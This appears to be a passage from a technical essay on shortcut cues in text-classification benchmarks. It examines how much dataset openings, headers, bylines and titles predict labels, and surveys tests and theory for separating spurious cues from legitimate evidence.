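On AG News, giving BERT only the first and last sentences lowers its score by just 0.0007, equivalent to about nine of the 12,760 test items. Those sentences are often the entire item, which makes the small drop less impressive. The Kerry item, for example, has a headline and two sentences, the first beginning "Count Sen. John Kerry of Massachusetts among those Boston baseball fans" and the second reading "President Bush says he's excited, too." Because the headline has no full stop, sentence-splitting software will usually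 attach it to the first sentence, leaving nothing outside the first and last sentences. Many other items have just one sentence after the headline, so their first sentence is the entire item.

File sizes show the same pattern. The shortened versions of AG News were on average only 11% smaller than the original, compared with 81% for IMDB and 93% for CMLA11. BERT's memory use on AG News still fell by 69%, but most of that saving probably came from Hossain and Kabir also lowering the maximum input from 512 tokens to 64.

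The score of 0.8902 for the last sentence alone is also hard to interpret, because in one-sentence items the "last sentence" is the whole text, including the headline. A better control uses only the ten words with the highest TF-IDF scores, meaning words that are frequent in one text and rare in the rest of the collection. This version scored 0.9042, so ten well-chosen words from anywhere in an AG News item are enough for most of the full-text score, though ten words are a quarter of an average item.

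The BBC result is better evidence that news articles put their topic first. Using only the first sentence of a 390-word article lowered the score by 0.018, or about four of the 223 test articles. But 20 keywords from anywhere in the article matched the full-text score of 0.9888, so the topic is also easy to find without the opening. The loss was larger on CMLA11, which has 11 classes and longer articles. Hossain and Kabir took its labels from folder names in the articles' web addresses, such as "sports". This is safer than labelling whole domains, because one publisher can contribute to many classes. But if a publisher contributed mostly to one class, its house style would still help predict the label.

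The first sentence has a retained share of 0.98 on AG News, 0.90 on CMLA11 and about 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups. These figures use macro F1 in place of accuracy, which is reasonable where the classes are about equally common.

The pattern also appears in models other than BERT. Hossain and Kabir tested the five best shortened versions of each dataset on six more transformers. Averaged over all seven models, F1 on AG News fell from 0.9445 with the full text to 0.9411 with the first and last sentences. On IMDB, it fell from 0.9461 with the full text to 0.8920 with the best of the five shortened versions.

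They also prompted Gemma-7B-IT, a fairly small language model, without training it on the datasets. Its accuracy on full BBC articles was 25%, hardly better than guessing among five classes. When given the first sentence and 15 nouns instead, it reached 57%. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.99 on the full articles, so they contain enough information to identify the topic. Gemma's gain probably reflects its trouble with long inputs more than anything about the articles. On IMDB, shortening the reviews reduced Gemma's accuracy from 69% to 63% or less.

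### DBpedia

DBpedia is a database that volunteers extract from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues chose 14 non-overlapping classes from it and randomly drew 40,000 training entries and 5,000 test entries from each. *Text classification with pixel embedding* (2019) lists the classes, which include Company, Athlete, Village, Plant, Album and Film. Each text is the title of a Wikipedia article followed by its abstract.

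The first sentence of an encyclopedia article normally identifies what kind of thing the subject is, which is what the classifier has to predict here. For example, given the invented but typical opening "Harrow Lane is a 1987 album by the Scottish band Fennimore", a person who knew the 14 classes could choose the right one after reading as far as "album".

A three-word test would not reach the word "album", which is sixth in the abstract. With the title in front, the text begins "Harrow Lane Harrow Lane is a 1987 album", and "album" is eighth. A classifier with k = 3 would see only "Harrow Lane Harrow", so it would have to work from names. Some names indicate the class, since a university's name usually includes "University" and Wikipedia adds "(album)" or "(film)" to titles that several articles could share. Other names give no clue to the class. With k = 10, the classifier would see the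 defining noun in most entries. For this dataset, the increase in score from k = 3 to k = 10 should be more interesting than either score alone.

The linear classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained provide indirect evidence about DBpedia openings, for which none of these sources reports a score. A classifier that counted single words was wrong on 3.39% of the test entries, while one that also counted phrases of up to five words was wrong on 1.37%, or about 60% fewer errors. The same change removed 29% of the errors on AG News and 17% on the two-class Amazon data. This is what one would expect if a formula such as "is a village in" identified the category of many DBpedia entries, because "village" alone can also appear in an article about a building or a river. However, the phrase-counting classifier also had ten times as many features, and neither classifier recorded where in the text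 a phrase occurred.

The abstracts are also short. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* gives their average length as 56 words, so a model that uses the whole abstract has the defining sentence and perhaps two more.

### 20 Newsgroups

The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains about 18,000 posts from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups that predates the web. Each post's label is the group where it appeared, such as rec.sport.hockey or sci.space. The raw posts have email-style headers, so nearly every text opens with "From:" and the sender's address.

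scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* prints one such post, a reply in an argument about morality. Its opening depends on how much of the surrounding material the software strips out:

| Removed before classification | First three words, split at spaces |
|---|---|
| Nothing | From: / the sender's address / (Jon |
| Headers | In / article / a message number ending in caltech.edu |
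| Headers and quoted text | If / you / force |

A three-word test on the raw posts would mainly measure how well the sender predicts the group, which should be fairly well because people tend to post in the same few groups. Removing only the headers leaves another piece of metadata at the front, the line identifying whose message the writer is answering. Only the third version opens with the writer's own words, and "If you force" gives very little indication of the topic.

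scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* measured the effect of this material on four of the groups, which cover atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. A naive Bayes classifier trained on raw posts had a macro F1 of 0.882 on raw test posts. The developers then removed headers, signatures and quoted text from the test posts, and the same classifier fell to 0.773. When they removed the material from the training posts as well, it scored 0.770.

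Retraining the classifier on clean posts recovered none of the lost score. If the classifier had learned to use addresses instead of available evidence about the topic, retraining should have recovered some of it, so 0.77 seems to be roughly what this method can get from the words themselves. The developers of scikit-learn later ran eight kinds of classifier on cleaned posts from the same four groups and got accuracies between 0.70 and 0.78.

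The words with the strongest weights for the atheism group included "keith", "livesey", "sgi" and "caltech", which are parts of people's names and addresses. "Caltech" was among them partly because it appeared in quotation lines in other people's replies. The 11-point drop therefore does not measure the effect of the opening alone, since the test removed three kinds of material together and two of them mostly come later in the post. Removing only the headers would isolate their effect, but scikit-learn does not report that test.

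The official split puts earlier posts in the training set and later posts in the test set. This weakens the cue slightly, because some people stop posting and others join. Hossain and Kabir pooled the posts and split them at random, so the same people and arguments appear in both sets. They do not say whether they removed the headers, so their first-sentence score of 0.5675 could come from header lines or from ordinary sentences. Twenty keywords from anywhere in the post scored 0.7472, closer to the full-text score of 0.7731. The first sentence is a poor summary of the rest, at least in this version of the dataset.

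### Bias in Bios

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built a dataset for predicting people's occupations from short biographies. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with two capitalised words followed by "is a" or "is an" and an occupation title. If a line began "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", their program labelled it "nurse". This produced 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations. The most common occupation is professor, with 118,400 biographies, so a classifier that always predicted "professor" would be right about 30% of the time.

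With this method, every biography names its label in the first sentence, so a program that extracted the phrase after "is a" would classify almost all of them correctly. The researchers avoided this problem by deleting the first sentence from the input. In their example, the classifier has to predict "nurse" from a text that starts "She graduated from Lehigh University".

Once the first sentence of a biography is deleted, the new opening often starts with a pronoun. Some occupations have more women than others, so "She" or "He" is evidence about the label. To study this effect, De-Arteaga and colleagues computed recall for women minus recall for men in each occupation, and compared that gap with the share of women in the occupation. For a bag-of-words classifier the correlation was 0.85, meaning that recall tended to be higher for whichever gender was the majority. When they deleted first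 names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the texts, the correlation fell only to 0.74 and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The explicit gender words therefore added little to accuracy, though they did affect whose biographies the classifier got wrong.

The occupation can also reappear later in the text. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique of an experiment with this dataset, prints one biography each from the nurse and professor classes. The first opens "She remains actively involved" and later lists jobs including "Staff Nurse". The second opens with "Dr.", which is a clue when the only other class is nurse, and later mentions an "Assistant Professor". A classifier that averaged the numerical representations of single words, without using their context, was 89% accurate on these two classes.

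The same post describes an experiment in which researchers trained a linear classifier on a sample where gender matched profession perfectly, then tested it on biographies where the two were unrelated. It was right 63% of the time. With the gendered words deleted from the training texts, a similar classifier reached 93.7%. Nobody seems to have trained a classifier on only the first three words of the remaining text, so it is unknown how much of this effect is due to an opening "She".

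### Film, business and product reviews

Reviews don't open with an agency tag or a defining sentence, and reviewers don't have to begin with a verdict. Hossain and Kabir cite "The movie was absolutely stunning" as a first sentence that reveals the label immediately, but its first three words, "The movie was", could begin a positive or a negative review.

The first three words make up about 1.3% of an average IMDB review, which is 231 words long. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that SST-2 phrases average 19 tokens, so three words are about a sixth of one. The strongest features it found in SST-2 were mostly short lists of opinion words. One checks whether a phrase contains "worst", "cheap" or "lazy". These checks apply to the whole phrase, so they do not show whether the words come early.

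For IMDB, the shortened versions that Hossain and Kabir tested give a fair idea of where the verdict is:

| What BERT received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Full review | 0.9358 |
| First and last sentence, 10 adjectives, 5 adverbs | 0.8938 |
| First and last sentence | 0.8817 |
| First sentence, 10 adjectives, 5 adverbs | 0.8703 |
| Last sentence, 10 adjectives, 5 adverbs | 0.8605 |
| First and second sentence | 0.8481 |
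| 10 adjectives, 5 adverbs | 0.8432 |

Sentiment cues seem to be spread throughout a review, with some concentration at the beginning and end. Fifteen adjectives and adverbs alone were enough for a score of 0.8432. Adding the last sentence to the first gave a score more than three points higher than adding the second, so reviewers seem to sum up at the end. But when the adjectives and adverbs were already included, adding the first sentence helped slightly more than adding the last. The best shortened version scored 4.2 points below the full review, a much larger loss than on AG News.

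There is no score for the first sentence alone. The first two sentences have a retained share of 0.80, and three words would surely have a much lower one. The 64-token limit may have lowered some of these scores, since two long sentences from a film review can exceed it.

Zhang and colleagues made their Yelp datasets from about 1.57 million reviews of businesses. In one version, the labels are star ratings, with equal numbers of reviews for each. The other has two classes, which they describe as negative for one and two stars and positive for three and four. The input is the review text without a title, and *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016) gives its average length as 153 words. I found no score for Yelp openings. In the stop-word test, BERT kept more than half of its gain over guessing with stop words alone, which suggests that the evidence is widely spread.

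Amazon is the most likely of the three to have a cue in the first three words. Zhang and colleagues started from almost 35 million product reviews written over 18 years, and their input is each review's title followed by its text. Customers often give their verdict in the title. To take an invented example, the title "Waste of money" would fill the whole three-word input and be enough to predict the label. None of these sources reports the obvious experiment of running the three-word test with and without titles.

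The existing error rates do not suggest that titles make the Amazon dataset trivial. On the two-class versions, the phrase-counting classifier misclassified 7.98% of Amazon reviews and 4.36% of Yelp reviews, although only the Amazon reviews had titles. Whatever the titles reveal is therefore not enough to make Amazon easier than Yelp. The comparison does not precisely measure the titles' effect, because Amazon reviews are also shorter, at 91 words, and cover products ranging from books to electronics.

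### Reading less of a long document

Researchers have long known that a classifier can often do without the end of a document. *Text Classification* (2011) used reinforcement learning to train a program that reads a document sentence by sentence and decides when to stop. The reward depended only on the final label, so there was no penalty for reading further. On news reports in eight categories, the program still used only 41% of the sentences on average, stopping almost at once on most reports and reading a few to the end. Its scores were close to those of a standard linear classifier using the full text. When a report could belong to several categories, the program read every sentence, presumably because a later one might always add another topic.

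Escalante and colleagues (2015) trained naive Bayes on full documents. Its scores on three topic datasets, including 20 Newsgroups, changed little when it used more than about half of each test text. They also tried training on partial documents, but found the resulting word probabilities unreliable. This is a problem for the three-word test on small datasets, where most openings will occur only once or twice, but less so on a very large dataset like DBpedia.

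In *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers*, Park, Vyas and Shah (2022) asked what BERT loses by ignoring everything after the first 512 tokens. They compared BERT with models that accept longer inputs, process a document in chunks or pick out important sentences. In the table, the scores for 20 Newsgroups and Hyperpartisan are accuracies, and the others are F1 scores pooled over all labels.

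| Dataset | Texts over 512 tokens | BERT, first 512 tokens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 51.3% | 73.09 | 73.22 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.7% | 84.79 | 85.52 |
| EU laws, sections reversed | 51.3% | 70.53 | 71.47 |
| Book summaries | 38.8% | 58.18 | 59.36 |
| Hyperpartisan (partisan news) | 53.5% | 92.00 | 95.69 |
| Book summaries, joined in pairs | 75.5% | 52.24 | 57.76 |

On four of the six datasets, truncation lowered the score by about a point or less. This is unsurprising for 20 Newsgroups, where most posts fit within the limit. The EU laws are a better test because half of them exceed it. Their first two sections, the header and the recitals, contain the most useful information about the subject. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the sections to move this information to the end, truncated BERT lost only 2.6 points, partly because half of the laws still fitted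 in full. The researchers also joined pairs of unrelated book summaries so that a correct answer needed information from both, which produced the largest gap in the table, 5.5 points.

*Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (2026) uses a much longer opening, assigning subject terms to German academic textbooks from their first 30,000 characters. In earlier trials, cutting the texts to this length lowered F1 only moderately. The paper suggests that this opening usually includes a table of contents or some other summary of the whole book.

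Truncated inputs like these still contain hundreds or thousands of words, so they show only that the end of a document is often redundant for classification, not that the first three words are enough. The table below lists what these sources report about each dataset's opening.

| Dataset | Possible cue in the opening | Origin of the cue | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Headline subject; agency or site tag | News style; feeds from agencies and websites | First sentence 0.9285, full text 0.9421 (macro F1). Tags: unmeasured |
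| DBpedia | Name, then a phrase saying what the thing is | Encyclopedia style | Unmeasured |
| 20 Newsgroups | Sender's address in the header | Raw posts kept with their metadata | Macro F1 of 0.882 fell to 0.770 without headers, signatures and quotes. Headers alone: unmeasured |
| Bias in Bios | Occupation in the first sentence; pronoun in the next | Search pattern that supplied the labels; ordinary biography style | Compilers deleted the first sentence. Opening of the remaining text: unmeasured |
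| IMDB | Early verdict | Reviewer's choice | First two sentences 0.8481, full text 0.9358 (macro F1). First sentence alone: unmeasured |
| Yelp | Early verdict | Reviewer's choice | Unmeasured |
| Amazon | Verdict in the title | Compilers put the title before the text | Unmeasured |

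## Telling a shortcut from legitimate evidence

A high score on the three-word test shows that the opening predicts the label, but not whether a classifier should use it. An unhappy customer's first words are part of the evidence a sentiment classifier should use, but a news agency's tag has no bearing on whether a story is true. We can tell such cases apart by asking whether changing the opening would change the correct label.

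### Four openings

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) express this idea as two probabilities about a text's correct label, not a model's prediction. For texts that have both the feature and the label, the *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change the correct label. For texts that have neither, the *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would give the text that label.

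Joshi and colleagues call a feature irrelevant if it has a low probability of being necessary for the label and a low probability of being sufficient for it. Their example is a director's name in a film review, since swapping "Spielberg" for another name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. By contrast, a reader often needs the word "not" to see that one sentence contradicts another, though the word doesn't create a contradiction by itself.

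Researchers can estimate the two probabilities by editing texts and asking people to relabel them, but knowledge of the task is often enough. The answers below are judgements based on that knowledge.

| Opening and label | Would replacing it change the correct label? | Would adding it produce the label? |
|---|---|---|
| "Who", for a question that asks for a person | Usually | Usually |
| "is a village in", for an encyclopedia entry about a village | Usually | Usually |
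| "Terrible service", for a negative review | Sometimes | Often |
| Agency tag, for a news item's topic or truth | No | No |

The word "who" is good evidence that a question asks for a person, since changing "Who is on the stage?" to "What is on the stage?" changes the kind of answer expected. There are exceptions, such as "Who won the 2010 World Cup?", which asks for a team. A high three-word score on such questions means the task is easy, and there is nothing wrong with a classifier that solves it this way. The benchmark may still be of little use for comparing strong models.

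The village entry is harder to judge because its label comes from a database, so editing the text would not change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that in some tasks the text determines the label, while in others it is better to think of the label as determining the text. In the second kind of task, we can ask whether the phrase would have been different if the subject belonged to another class, such as rivers. Here it would, so the phrase is legitimate evidence. That does not settle whether the phrase belongs in the input, and Bias in Bios deliberately leaves out a similar one.

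"Terrible service" can open a favourable review ("Terrible service, but the noodles are worth it"), and a review that also complains about cold food would still be negative without the phrase. A good classifier should give the phrase weight but also use the rest of the review.

The agency tag is the only shortcut cue of the four. An item about company profits is still business news without "AP -" in front, and typing "(Reuters)" above an invented story doesn't make it true. Because Reuters is a reliable agency, its name is a sensible reason to believe a report if the reader knows the report came from there. But a classifier can't use the tag to confirm the source, because it receives only the text and anybody can copy a tag.

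### The competency-problems argument

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a much stricter view. They argue that in complex language-understanding tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Context can reverse what any word contributes. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence.
2. A competent speaker knows this and doesn't decide what a text means from one word. The information is in how the words combine.
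3. A test of understanding should not reward a program for answers it can reach without considering those combinations.
4. In a proper test, therefore, each word taken alone should leave all the labels equally likely. With two labels, p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x. Any departure from this is an artefact.

Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets the last condition a *competency problem*. They accept that "amazing" occurs more often in favourable reviews and that it makes sense to use this fact if the goal is just to sort reviews. They call the word "a red herring" only when the goal is to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. By this standard, "Terrible" at the start of a review is a useful feature in a tool for finding complaints, even though it is an artefact in a benchmark of understanding.

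They also model how artefacts get into a dataset. Imagine a person who draws examples from an unbiased source and throws away a proportion r of those that combine a given word with the negative label. Half of the examples with that word were positive and all of these survive. The other half were negative and a share 1 − r survives. The proportion of positives among the remaining examples is

p = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

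If r is 0.5, two-thirds of the examples with the word are positive. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the imbalance easier to detect.

The statistical test for an artefact compares the observed proportion p̂ with the proportion p₀ expected if the word carried no information:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. The same formula works for a three-word opening. In the earlier example, 40 of the 70 reviews that begin "This is a" are positive. If the two labels are equally common in the dataset, p̂ is 0.571, p₀ is 0.5, and z is 0.071 / 0.060, or about 1.2, so the imbalance could easily be chance. If 700 of 1,225 such reviews were positive, the proportion would be the same but z would be 5.

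SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one-third. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in its vocabulary. To allow for so many tests, they divided their significance threshold of 0.01 by 28,000, which requires a z of about 5. A very large number of words still exceeded that value. The words most strongly tied to "neutral" were "for" and "to", which occur very often but had only slightly uneven proportions.

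To see whether models had picked up these slight imbalances, the researchers gave a fine-tuned model single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word in a sentence.

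The weakest step in the argument is from the third premise to the fourth. That context can reverse any word doesn't mean it reverses each word half the time. A fair sample of real reviews will contain more sincere uses of "terrible" than ironic ones, so it will fail the test even if nobody made a mistake collecting it.

### Informative features and features that should not matter

Eisenstein's reply separates two properties that are treated as one in the competency argument. A feature is *informative* if knowing it changes the probabilities of the labels. The label is *invariant* to a feature if changing that feature alone never changes the correct label. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive labels. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

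He uses a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other. Each sentence has a food, a verb phrase and an adjective. In one setting, 40% of the sentences are positive about pizza, 40% are negative about sushi, 10% are negative about pizza and 10% are positive about sushi. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label 80% of the time, even though swapping the foods would never change a label. This is the classic artefact, and the prediction fails on data from people who prefer sushi.

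The opposite case needs only four equally common sentences:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The soup is delicious | Positive |
| The soup isn't delicious | Negative |
| The soup is disappointing | Negative |
| The soup isn't disappointing | Positive |

Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so the set passes the competency test. Yet changing "is" to "isn't" always reverses the label. In such a dataset, negation must be exactly as common as its absence for both labels. Eisenstein concludes that in realistic language almost every word will be informative, so informativeness alone can't identify the harmful cues. He recommends concentrating on informative features that should not affect the label. Deciding which features should not affect the label requires knowledge of the task, which no statistic computed from the dataset can replace.

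Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, raise a different objection. They note that researchers use "spurious" for at least three things: a correlation with no apparent reason behind it, a correlation that fails in new contexts, and any correlation between a word and a label. If single words are suspect because context can reverse them, then so are pairs of words. In their example, the training set is "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing every combination of words as well would leave a model nothing to learn from. A three-word opening is also a combination of words, so testing words one at a time can miss it.

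They also defend relying on default meanings. People rarely state all the context, and a reader who assumes that someone who received a gift is happy will usually be right. On this view, understanding language includes treating "Terrible service" as a sign of a negative review until the rest of the text suggests otherwise.

The replies are more convincing than the strict standard for most topic and sentiment benchmarks, where developers want correct labels on ordinary texts. Gardner and colleagues' test is still a good way to find candidate shortcuts, but it flags both the agency tag and "Terrible service", so someone has to apply the invariance question to each.

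### Swapping the openings

To find out how a trained classifier uses an opening, one can put one class's opening on another class's text and see whether the prediction matches the class of the opening or the body. Unlike the three-word test, this uses the full-text classifier without retraining. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two tests of this sort. An *invariance test* changes something that should not affect the label, so a good classifier's prediction should stay the same. A *sensitivity test* makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, so the prediction should change.

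Swapping an agency tag is an invariance test. The test replaces the opening words of correctly classified fake articles with "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -" and counts how many the classifier then labels real. Because splicing in any new opening may cause errors, a control gives each fake article the opening of another fake article. In a hypothetical case where accuracy is 96% in the control and 40% with Reuters openings, about 56 points of the loss are due to the class of the opening. The control matters even more when there are only two classes, because every error then matches the class of the Reuters opening, whatever caused it.

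Swapping works less well for the other openings. If an entry begins "Harrow is a village in" and continues with a river's length and tributaries, no label is clearly right. Adding "Terrible service" to the start of a glowing review makes the review mixed, so people would have to label it again.

In the closest measured example, Zhou and colleagues added the sentence "I wrote this review in [place]" to the start of Yelp reviews. In the training data, the place was always a country for five-star reviews, always a city for one-star reviews, and a mix of the two for ratings in between. When they reversed these proportions in the test data, BERT's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 38.1%. On a four-class emotion dataset with a similar design, it fell from 91.5% to 33.7%. None of the places in the test data had appeared in training, so BERT must have learned something about countries and cities in general.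 A test of only the first three words would have missed this cue, because every text begins "I wrote this". The planted cue was extremely strong, and natural openings may have a smaller effect.

A model can also depend on a cue without following it. In one set of records that *Auditing Failure Attribution* examines, the agent's written reasoning stops at the faulty step, so the last step with reasoning is nearly always the faulty one. The researchers added task-related reasoning to the later steps, which moved this cue to the end of the record and left the error in place. Accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points for judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, and by at most 9 for judges without this fine-tuning. Yet of the fine-tuned judges' answers that had been at the old stopping point, at most 8.4% moved to the new one, and most of the new errors fell between the two. Results from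 an opening swap with several classes should therefore include both the share of predictions that follow the opening and the drop in accuracy on the body's label.

One can also keep the suspicious part of the input and change the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this for SNLI in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose items that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise put her on the ox in the Sahara.

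A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI was right on 73% of the 300 rewritten items, compared with 91% on the normal test set. A bag-of-words model was right on 16%. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise most of the time, despite the cues in the hypotheses. But on items where the rewriting changed the correct label from "neutral" to "entailment", it was right only 42% of the time.

Rewriting can change more than the cue being tested. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with another cue, word overlap between the two sentences. They tested RoBERTa on high-overlap pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise. It scored 93.6% on such pairs from MultiNLI but 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a set written to defeat this cue. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the lower score may reflect unfamiliar grammar instead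 of reliance on overlap.

Random pairing avoids the work of rewriting. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* replaces the premise with one from another item, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counts how many non-neutral predictions change. Between 47% and 82% changed for models trained on MultiNLI. For models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about passages that includes unanswerable ones, at least 97% changed after a similar swap, even though models given only part of the input had scored far above the baseline there too. A high partial-input score is therefore a poor guide to what full-input models do. The SQuAD result makes the models look slightly better than they are, though, because random pairs share few words, so a model could pass by checking for shared words without understanding either part.

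### UNMASK: finding a pattern and checking that a model uses it

*UNMASK* automatically proposes and tests surface patterns in separate steps. A language model, GPT-4o, reads unlabelled examples and proposes patterns, writing each as a small program that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter then keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

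GPT-4o then makes small edits that remove each surviving pattern but keep the correct label, and another language model checks the edits. If the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one the classifier uses.

| Task | Patterns tested | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
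|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 8 | 0 | not tested |

On MultiNLI, BERT used three patterns that didn't affect RoBERTa, so the same artefact can matter for one model and not for another. The pattern with the strongest statistical association was a premise with a word like "always" and a hypothesis with a word like "never". It multiplied the odds of "contradiction" by ten but failed verification on both models. *UNMASK* treats this as a sign that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern, but the evidence is thin because the check had only 27 edited pairs for this pattern. The average fall was 7.4 points, larger than for some patterns that passed, and a test this small would detect an effect of that size only about a third of the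 time.

Removing the sentiment patterns, which were lists of opinion words, changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. *UNMASK* reasonably counts these words as part of what the task measures. But its appendix also says that models have "learned to ignore" the correlations, and this result doesn't support that claim. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, for example by replacing "terrible" with another unfavourable word. A model could rely fully on both words and still give the same answer before and after the edit. The results also come from one training run of one model.

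The toxicity results show why verification can't determine whether a cue is legitimate. Several of the patterns were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. The pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are legitimate evidence of toxicity. Because both kinds passed the same check, a person still has to decide which of the model's cues it should be using.

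### When a partial-input baseline fails

A low score on the opening words does not prove that a dataset has no shortcut cue. Feng and colleagues showed this by making three copies of each SNLI item, giving the copies the three different labels, and replacing each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can do no better than chance. A model with the full input can simply read the label in the premise.

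Some shortcuts in SNLI involve both the premise and the hypothesis. When a BERT model that saw only the hypothesis was also given the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the noun "camera" led the model to correctly change its answer to "contradiction". A camera doesn't contradict crying, but children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling.

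This could happen with opening words, as in an invented dataset of sports and business news from two websites. Site A takes its sports reports from the Associated Press and its business reports from Reuters, and Site B does the reverse. Each article opens with a byline and ends with its site's standard notice, and the four combinations of site and topic are equally common.

| First three words | Last line | Label |
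|---|---|---|
| By Associated Press | Site A's notice | Sports |
| By Reuters Staff | Site A's notice | Business |
| By Associated Press | Site B's notice | Business |
| By Reuters Staff | Site B's notice | Sports |

Half of the articles with each byline are about sports, so a classifier trained on the first three words scores 50%, the same as the majority baseline, and the retained share is 0. The last line alone is just as uninformative. But the byline and the last line together always determine the label, so a transformer that combines them can score 100% without using the text of the story.

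Suppose the stories are hard to classify, and a classifier without the byline gets only 70% right. Removing the opening would then reveal the shortcut if the classifier were a transformer, since its accuracy would fall from 100% to 70%. The same test would not reveal it with a linear bag-of-words classifier, because no set of word weights can make a Reuters byline count towards business on one site and towards sports on the other. The linear classifier would score 50% on the opening alone and about 70% on the text with or without the opening, so the dataset would appear to have no shortcut.

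## Why trained models rely on the cue

Training reinforces any rule that reduces errors on the training texts, so a classifier is likely to use a shortcut cue if the dataset contains one. If a news agency's tag already gives the right answer for most articles, the classifier has few errors left from which to learn about the stories themselves. A trained classifier may still not use a cue, as *UNMASK* found with some of the patterns it tested.

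### A logistic model with two features

Logistic regression shows the process in its simplest form. The model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability:

z = w_cue · x_cue + w_content · x_content

P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Both weights start at zero. With a step size of 1, each training step changes a weight by the average, over all training texts, of

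(1 − p) · y · x

Here p is the probability the model currently gives the correct label, y is +1 for real articles and −1 for fake ones, and x is the feature's value in that text. This average is the negative of the *gradient* of the loss with respect to that weight. The factor 1 − p is the model's error on the text. Once that error is small, the text barely changes any weight.

In an invented news dataset, half the articles are real. The cue is an agency tag, which every real article has (+1) and every fake one lacks (−1). The content feature is evidence in the story itself. It appears in only a fifth of the articles, where it always points to the correct label, and is 0 in the rest. The last column shows the result of training on the content feature alone.

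| Training steps | Cue weight | Content weight | Content gradient | Content weight without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.40 | 0.014 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 4.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 2.91 |

At the start, the error is 0.5 on every article. The cue's gradient is 0.5 and the content feature's is 0.1, because the content feature appears in fewer articles. After ten steps, the cue has made the model at least 90% sure of the correct label for every article, so the content feature's gradient has dropped to about a seventh of its starting value, although the feature is as reliable as before. Its weight keeps growing but reaches only about 1.1 after 10,000 steps, compared with 2.91 after 100 steps without the cue.

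This model classifies every article correctly after a single step, so its accuracy on a random split would not show that it relies on the tag. If somebody adds the tag to a fake article that also contains the content evidence that it is fake, the score after 100 steps is 4.50 − 0.69 = 3.81, and the model assigns a 98% probability to the article being real.

Most real cues have exceptions. Suppose the tag suggests the wrong label for 5% of articles and the model has no other feature. The cue's weight then settles at ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which gives a probability of 95% to whichever label the tag suggests. The average error is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, about a fifth of what it was at the start. Half of this error comes from the 5% of articles that are exceptions. These articles are now the best source of information about other features, but a large network can also reduce the error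 by memorising them.

### The same effect in neural networks

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect *gradient starvation*. It proved that when every item in a class has one feature and only a fraction has a second, as in the news example, a network learns the rarer feature more slowly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. The network used both the horizontal and vertical positions of the points. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes, the network learned to use only horizontal position.

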